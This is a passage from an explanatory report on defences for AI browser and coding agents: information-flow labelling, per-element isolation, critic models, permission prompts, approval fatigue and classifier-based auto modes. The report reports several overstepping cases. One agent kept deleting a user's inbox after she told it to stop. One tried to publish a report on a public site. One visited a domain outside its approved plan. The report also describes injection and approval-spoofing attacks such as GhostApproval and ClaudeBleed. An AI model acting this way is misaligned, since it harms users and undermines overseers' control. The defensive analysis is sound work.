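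| A traveller's comment | Untrusted | Everyone | `[var_1]` |
| A saved card number | Trusted | The user and the ticket site | `[var_2]` |

SPIDES treats everything on an unlisted site as untrusted and public.

The main model can use a placeholder without seeing what it stands for. If it types `[var_2]` into the payment form, the scaffold inserts the card number. The main model can also have a quarantined model process the hidden text and get the result back as another placeholder. If the main model needs to see the text itself, it can request it, but the context then permanently takes on the stricter label. Once the model has read the traveller's comment, SPIDES treats all its later decisions as possibly influenced by a stranger.

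Before each action, the scaffold applies one or both of these rules:

- **Trusted action:** neither the context nor the action's input contains anything untrusted.
- **Permitted flow:** the destination may read all the confidential data that could be in the action. If $R_{\text{ctx}}$ is the set of permitted readers for what the model has seen, and $R_{\text{arg}}$ is the set for the placeholders in the action's input, the destination $o$ must satisfy $o \in R_{\text{ctx}} \cap R_{\text{arg}}$.

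SPIDES requires a click, page change or form submission on a trusted site to pass the trusted-action rule, because the user may be signed in there. Typing without submitting, or any interaction with an untrusted site, needs to pass only one of the rules. If an action doesn't pass, SPIDES prompts the user. It always blocks tools that run arbitrary code, because it can't predict their effects.

An agent that leaves the comment hidden can therefore buy the ticket without the user's approval, whatever the comment contains. If it opens the comment and then clicks "Pay", the user has to approve the purchase.

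Zverev and colleagues tested the design with five models on their 28 imitation websites. The table combines their separate rates for different kinds of task and attack.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 86.1% | 95.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 77.2% | 95.0% | 0% |
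| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 82.2% | 92.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 67.1% | 57.5% | 0% |

SPIDES reduced task completion by 5 to 11 points with three of the models and raised it by 9 points with Opus 5.5. Without SPIDES, the provider's safety classifiers blocked some Opus 5.5 tasks because attached documents contained login details or phishing messages. SPIDES kept those documents out of the main model's input. The estimated cost of a task rose from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42, depending on the model.

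The zeros follow from the design only while its assumptions hold. The simulated user approved every request during harmless tasks and refused every request that an attacker had influenced. The imitation sites had correct labels throughout. Zverev and colleagues expect labelling to be no great burden for most site operators, who already provide similar information for accessibility. Iqbal doubts that this kind of approach would work on the real web. Sites have been slow to adopt even established security measures, and their owners often don't know what other companies' scripts add to a page.

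His objection is serious because SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted. If an advertiser's script wrote text into a part of the page not labelled untrusted, the model would receive it as the site's own. An incorrect list of trusted sites would cause similar errors.

SPIDES also gives little protection against the model's own mistakes. As long as nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, SPIDES lets it type confidential data into any site without approval. Because the reader labels identify websites rather than people, SPIDES cannot always distinguish an authorised recipient from an unauthorised one on the same site.

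### INTACT: one element at a time

Iqbal's own system, INTACT, needs no labels from websites. It assumes that the site's operator is honest, that the attacker is an outside party with some content on the page, and that the model will follow any instruction it reads. As the page loads, INTACT records which script created or changed each element. It also works out what each element can do under the rules of HTML. For instance, a link can open another page, while a heading outside any link can't do anything.

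The model then receives one element at a time. Its input contains the user's request, that element's code, and a log of the actions chosen so far, which omits the text of other elements. The model outputs whether the task requires clicking, typing in or selecting from this element, and the scaffold applies that output only to this element. If a stranger's note tells agents to click "Pay", the model can at most choose to click the note. The scaffold rejects that choice because the note is not clickable. It also requires the user's approval before acting on any element from a third party.

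Iqbal inserted one attack into each of 1,091 saved copies of real pages and instructed the model, GPT-6 Luna, to obey injections. An ordinary planner that read the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got past the planner, and each of those would at most have led to a request for the user's consent.

INTACT was strongest against attacks that tried to make the agent act on another element. Only 8 of these 545 attacks got through. In another 546 attacks, the attacker used their own text box to ask for data from elsewhere on the page. The planner chose an action on the attacker's elements in 132 of these, most often clicking a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form. It never copied the data, though it once guessed the first word correctly.

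In one demonstration, the payment company's frame on a shop's checkout page contained an invisible box that asked for the names of the items in the cart, which browsers would not normally let the company read. The ordinary planner typed them in. With INTACT, the item names were not in the model's input when it considered that box.

The same restriction prevents useful work. The model never sees two prices together, so INTACT could not choose the cheapest of thirty trains. Iqbal reports that isolation disrupted only 3.7% of tasks, which is probably too low. He had an AI judge assess whether each plan had picked suitable elements, rather than running the plans. The 3.7% are the tasks for which the judge found only the ordinary plan suitable. The judge could not reach a verdict on about a third of the plans, and it rated 10% of INTACT's plans clearly unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the ordinary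 ones.

Planning took a median of 83 seconds and 55 calls to the model, compared with 2.5 seconds and a single call. The cost only doubled, to about half a cent. Iqbal estimates that running the calls in parallel would cut the time to about 12.5 seconds, but he has not built this version.

INTACT requested consent on only 112 of the 1,091 harmless tasks, about half of them because of cookie notices. It would request consent too rarely on sites full of users' posts, because it treats whatever the site delivers as the site's own content. For example, a link in a Reddit comment would not trigger a consent request if Reddit's server had sent it. The design also does not cover attacks that extend over several pages.

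### Chrome's critic and origin sets

Chrome's planner reads page content directly, so Parker accepts that an injection can deceive it. Google therefore added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the page's content. After a veto the planner tries again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user. CaMeL, which Google names as a partial inspiration, keeps untrusted text away from the planner, whereas Chrome checks the planner's decisions afterwards.

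The critic should stop an agent from opening a bank's website when the user wanted a T-shirt. But the critic is also a model that can misjudge, and an attacker who controls the planner can influence the critic's input through the actions the planner proposes. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that even a tool call the user wanted, such as a message to a teammate, may leak confidential data that the agent picked up earlier. Checking whether the message fits the task would not reveal the leak, but labels on the data could.

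Chrome's other main limit is on which origins the agent can use. Parker describes two sets for each task, read-only origins whose pages the agent may read and read-writable origins where it may also click and type. If a user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be read-only and the grocery shop read-writable. A gating function that is not exposed to web content decides which origins are relevant, and the browser does not send the model any content from the others, including frames. Leaked data could then reach only the read-writable sites. Ordinary code also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, to keep private data out of them.

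The first version tracked only the read-writable set. This may be why Chrome with Gemini read a framed page from another site when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it in early 2026. Berschadski wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* (August 2026) that Google was limiting agents to origins strictly relevant to the task, but did not mention separate sets. Iqbal points out that even the full design would leave a gap, because hiding unrelated frames does not remove text that an advertiser's script has written into the main page.

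Neither of Google's accounts of these controls gives an attack success rate with or without them. The restrictions on origins and addresses should limit the damage from many attacks, but Google has not shown by how much.

### The guarantees compared

| Defence | What it guarantees | What the guarantee depends on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation and least privilege | The agent cannot use accounts, files or hosts outside its environment | Correct limits, and no leak through a permitted service | Tasks that need the missing access fail |
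| Rule of Two | The agent lacks one of the powers that the worst attacks need | Developers count every power, including what memory brings back | Signed-in browsing usually needs supervision |
| CaMeL | Untrusted data cannot add steps to the plan, and policies control where data goes | Complete policies and a task that the model can plan in advance | Someone must maintain the policies, and users must approve exceptions |
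| SPIDES | Untrusted content cannot influence actions in the user's accounts without approval | Correct labels, a correct list of trusted sites and a careful user | Up to 11 points fewer tasks completed, about twice the token cost, and 1.84 approvals per completed task |
| INTACT | One element's text cannot cause an action on another, and third-party elements need consent | An honest site operator and scripts that do not tamper with the tracking | 34 times the planning time, and no comparison between elements |
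| Chrome | In the full design, the agent can read and act only on approved origins; the critic guarantees nothing | A gating model that approves the right origins | Extra model checks and confirmations, with no published figures |

### False data within a permitted action

An attacker who cannot give the agent instructions can still give it false information. Suppose a user asks the agent to book the hotel with the best reviews, and a hotel's owner has posted fifty fake reviews. If the agent books this hotel, it has followed the request, used only permitted tools and sent the payment to the right site.

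Zverev and colleagues included six attacks of this kind, which they call data injection. They also tested Untrusted Content Masking, an earlier defence that hides untrusted text from the main model but lets a quarantined model pass it a number or a choice from a fixed list. The defence blocked every attack that relied on instructions. Attacks that used false data still succeeded in 43% to 63% of trials, depending on the model, because a false number can change the main model's decision as easily as an instruction can.

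SPIDES stopped all six attacks without detecting that the data was false. It required approval whenever an important action depended on untrusted content. In these trials, GPT-5.6 Sol took the user's place and refused any action that the attacker's data had influenced. A real user asked to approve booking a well-reviewed hotel, which is what they had requested, would have little reason to refuse.

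## Do permission prompts and human approval protect the user?

Permission prompts catch few harmful actions once users are used to approving them. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among routine requests, and only 13.6% refused it. An automatic check by a second model blocked 89% of the same commands, but a similar check did far worse when the user's request was ambiguous. Public cybersecurity bodies advise organisations to limit what an agent can reach and to reserve human approval for actions with serious consequences.

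### What the user decides, and when

A confirmation step is reliable only if the scaffold enforces it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in the model's input, so the model could fail to follow it.

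Scaffolds can involve the user in several ways:

| Form | What the user decides | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Site approval | Which websites the agent may use | Harmful actions on an approved site |
| Action approval | Whether a particular payment, message or login goes ahead | Any action the scaffold does not treat as sensitive |
| Watching | When to stop the agent | Actions too quick for a person to follow |
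| Logged-out browsing | Whether the agent gets the user's accounts | False information on pages; tasks that need an account |
| Trust in a whole project | Whether the tool may work in a folder at all | Whatever the project does afterwards |
| Standing rules | Which kinds of action to allow, query or forbid | Actions that the scaffold sorts into the wrong kind |

Claude in Chrome has a restrictive mode that requires the user to approve the agent's plan, including the sites it will visit, before it starts. Borah reports that in testing, the agent visited a domain outside the approved plan, with no attacker involved. Ordinary code could prevent this by checking each new address against the approved list.

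A scaffold can pause whenever the user switches to another tab, to make sure that someone is watching. But an open tab does not guarantee attention, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* notes that agents can act faster than people can review. OpenAI recommended that Atlas users use logged-out browsing where possible, a safeguard that does not depend on the user's attention.

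### Approval without reading

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate does not prove that users are careless, but it helps explain how they could get into the habit of approving prompts without reading them. If one prompt in 500 is dangerous, a user who does this makes the right choice 499 times, saves time on each one, and may never learn about the mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

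Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

People respond differently to whole plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents. A plan arrives once, before the work begins, and is easier to judge than an isolated command. Some of those rejections must come from users who wanted a different approach rather than from safety concerns, so the figure shows that users read plans but not that they would notice a dangerous one.

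In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt in each coding session with a dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful because they worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them.

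Adding human review to the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers had refused just 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check allowed.

### People without software backgrounds

In Yan's study, 113 people who did not work in software each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions in everyday email, travel and shopping tasks. The tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass that nobody had requested. In one group, the agent asked the user to approve every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

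| Design | Average number of prompts | Overreach approved when prompted | Overreach blocked in total | Average time, including set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model screens actions first | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask" and then approved most of the requests. This group's approval rate is a little misleading, since anyone who had chosen "never" received no prompt. But the share of overreach blocked includes those automatic refusals, and it was still the lowest of the three groups.

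The screening model had referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, so a person had approved every one that went ahead in that group, and better detection would not have stopped them.

Some approvals may have been sensible. Most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach because the task had not mentioned a call. Without that action, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%. The difference between the first and third groups was statistically reliable, but Yan assigned some later recruits only to the third group, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Participants felt similarly in control under all three designs.

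### Predicting the user's answer

A program might learn to answer permission prompts for people who want to be asked but tire of answering. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, tested this idea. The 205 participants, recruited in the United States, imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a travel booking service. For each item of data, they could choose to share it always, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. Five questions included data that the task did not need, and every question carried a warning that some of the data might be unnecessary.

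Participants shared unneeded data 78.2% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they had already judged it unnecessary.

The predictor gave a language model, o3-mini, the user's earlier decisions and details such as age range and attitude to privacy. A second program looked for people who had made similar decisions and passed its most confident suggestions to the model.

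The predictor was right on 85.1% of 7,563 decisions. It granted 15.2% of the requests that users had refused and denied 14.8% of those they had allowed. In 1,000 requests with the same mix of allowed and refused, it would make about 47 unwanted disclosures and 103 unnecessary refusals. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when only high-confidence predictions were used, but these covered about a quarter of the requests, and the user had to decide the rest.

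These results are less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. Participants had allowed 69% of the requests, so a program that approved every request would have been 69% accurate. Without any record of the user's earlier decisions, the predictor was only 66.9% accurate, although it would have made far fewer unwanted disclosures than the program that approved everything. Adding the user's decisions from one to four earlier questions raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

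The test also included only "always" and "never" answers. More than half of all answers applied to a single occasion, and the study does not show whether a program could predict those. Even a perfect predictor would reproduce the user's habit of sharing too much, so it could reduce the number of prompts without making the user's choices safer.

### When the prompt misdescribes the action

A user who reads every prompt carefully can still approve the wrong thing if the model writes the description. Suppose an injection has misled the agent booking the train. Its prompt might read "Shall I hold your seat?" when the next click will pay £340 to a different company. In GhostApproval, Claude Code's prompt similarly described an edit to a project file when the edit would change Claude's own settings.

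The scaffold can avoid this by generating the confirmation from the action it is about to run. Before submitting a payment form, it can use ordinary code to copy the site's address, the recipient and the amount into the confirmation. SOPGuard similarly displays the two origins involved in a transfer.

Permission prompts are more reliable for some actions than for others. An email tool has separate fields for the recipient and the message, so the scaffold can read exactly what will be sent. On a web page, the scaffold may be able to detect only that the agent is about to click a button labelled "Continue". The label comes from the site, and only the site's server determines what happens after the click.

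Accurate wording is also not enough to make people refuse. In Yan's study, every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount, and did not recommend approval. Participants who saw all 18 prompts still approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions.

The scaffold must also make sure that the approval comes from a person. Borah writes that ClaudeBleed, an attack disclosed in May 2026, sent approvals repeatedly until the extension accepted one, then rewrote the page so that the agent misidentified the action it was approving. A confirmation button would be harder for a program to press if it were in the browser's own interface, where web pages and other extensions can't reach it. For the most sensitive accounts, Borah recommends that the application itself require a further login step, which does not depend on the agent's scaffold.

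### Prompts only for irreversible actions

A scaffold can interrupt less often by asking only about actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, in the hope that people will read rare prompts more carefully. Yan's results don't support this, because participants who saw 10 or 11 prompts approved a larger share of overreach than those who saw 18. But the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, which is too short to produce much fatigue, so the idea remains plausible for people who use an agent all day.

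Irreversible actions can be hard to identify. Reading a private message changes nothing in the mailbox, yet the user cannot withdraw the message once the model's provider has received it. A scaffold that asked for approval only before making changes would have missed two of Yan's seven overreaching actions, both of which read private data.

Software also makes mistakes when it sorts tools by their effects. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 label 120 tools from their descriptions and then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% and raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The test used ordinary descriptions, but a supplier could write a misleading one to make its tool look harmless.

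### Approval by a second model

Auto mode, Anthropic's replacement for most permission prompts, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. A classifier checks each tool call, especially for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks a call, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the scaffold returns to manual approval. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week.

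In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision.

Such a check can allow a harmful action or stop a harmless one, but few published tests give both error rates. In earlier Anthropic figures reported by the security vendor Backslash Security, the classifier missed 17% of overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of legitimate ones. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich found much higher error rates with AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios such as cleaning up old code branches.

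| Test | Who or what decided | Harmful or unwanted actions allowed | Acceptable actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment, clearly dangerous commands | Paid testers | 86.4% | Not published |
| Same commands | Auto mode | 11% | Not published |
| Apollo Research, synthetic attacks | Auto mode, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% | Not published |
| Earlier Anthropic figures | Auto mode | 17% | 0.4% |
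| AmPermBench, ambiguous requests | Auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Yan's 18 actions | Claude Sonnet 5 with a written prompt | 0 of 7 | 3 of 11 |

The main reason for the gap between 11% and 81% is probably the difference in tasks. A command that would destroy a database looks dangerous whatever the user wanted. If the user says only to delete old branches, the classifier has to guess which ones, and a command that deletes the wrong branch looks much like one that deletes the right branch. AmPermBench also tested an older model, and another Claude model did most of the grading, with some human checks.

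Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who chose auto mode may have worked on different kinds of tasks, so this difference is weaker evidence than the experiment.

Anthropic commissioned the test closest to browser agents from Trajectory Labs, which gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the same browser tools and ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Against three Claude models, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded with permission checks off and none succeeded in auto mode, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. OpenAI's equivalent reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model and did not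 adapt to either check.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer fewer prompts. Its *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Still, the company recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its first announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, where a harmful action that auto mode fails to block can do less damage.

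### Why organisations get different advice

In December 2025, the advisory firm Gartner told companies' security chiefs to block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future", according to Thurrott's *Gartner*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's concerns, including prompt injection, stolen credentials, mistaken purchases and employees who have the browser complete their security training.

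Gartner allowed for later trials. Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, which presents the firm's case, suggests pilots for staff who understand AI well, limited to low-risk tasks without sensitive data, with users watching the agent closely and stopping it if it behaves strangely. Xu (2026), in *企業がAIブラウザを当面禁止すべき理由*, a Japanese version of the article, adds that companies already running pilots should turn off data retention and have users regularly delete stored histories and memories. Gartner does not appear to have withdrawn its recommendation to block AI browsers by late 2026, although Atlas, one of its two main examples, no longer exists.

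Companies that sell browser security argue against banning AI browsers. LayerX Security (2026) claims that a ban will fail because "productivity always wins". Its product detects which browsers employees use, separates the agent's actions from the person's, and can keep the agent off sensitive sites. LayerX profits if companies accept this argument, but the concern about bans is reasonable. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in its November 2026 review about "shadow AI", the use of unapproved tools by staff.

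Agent vendors provide their own controls. Administrators can set Claude Code's permission mode for the whole organisation, turn auto mode off, or specify actions that the classifier must never approve, even when an employee requests them. *10 Browser Security Vendors Making Moves In 2026* (Alspach, 2026) lists Google and Microsoft alongside security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as companies expanding in browser security.

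On 1 May 2026, government agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, which CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced as *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) summarises the advice as deploying agents in stages, for low-risk tasks only, with strict limits on access and continuous monitoring. Under the guidance, a person should approve high-impact actions, and CyberScoop reports that the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

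The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* says formal guidance will replace it. Heaton (2026) explains in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, then apply stronger controls the more freely it acts. They should not rely on the model's built-in safety features.

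Gartner and the agencies gave different advice partly because they had different audiences. Gartner was writing about finished browsers that employees could install themselves, with default settings that favoured convenience. The agencies were also addressing organisations that build and run agents. Those organisations can give each agent its own identity and narrow permissions. For an employee's browser, the nearest equivalent is Borah's suggestion to keep email, cloud consoles and source code out of the profile the agent uses.

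Gartner also objects that an AI browser may send the contents of open tabs to the vendor's servers just to summarise a page. Approval prompts would not prevent this, because the data leaves the company before the agent proposes an action for the user to approve.
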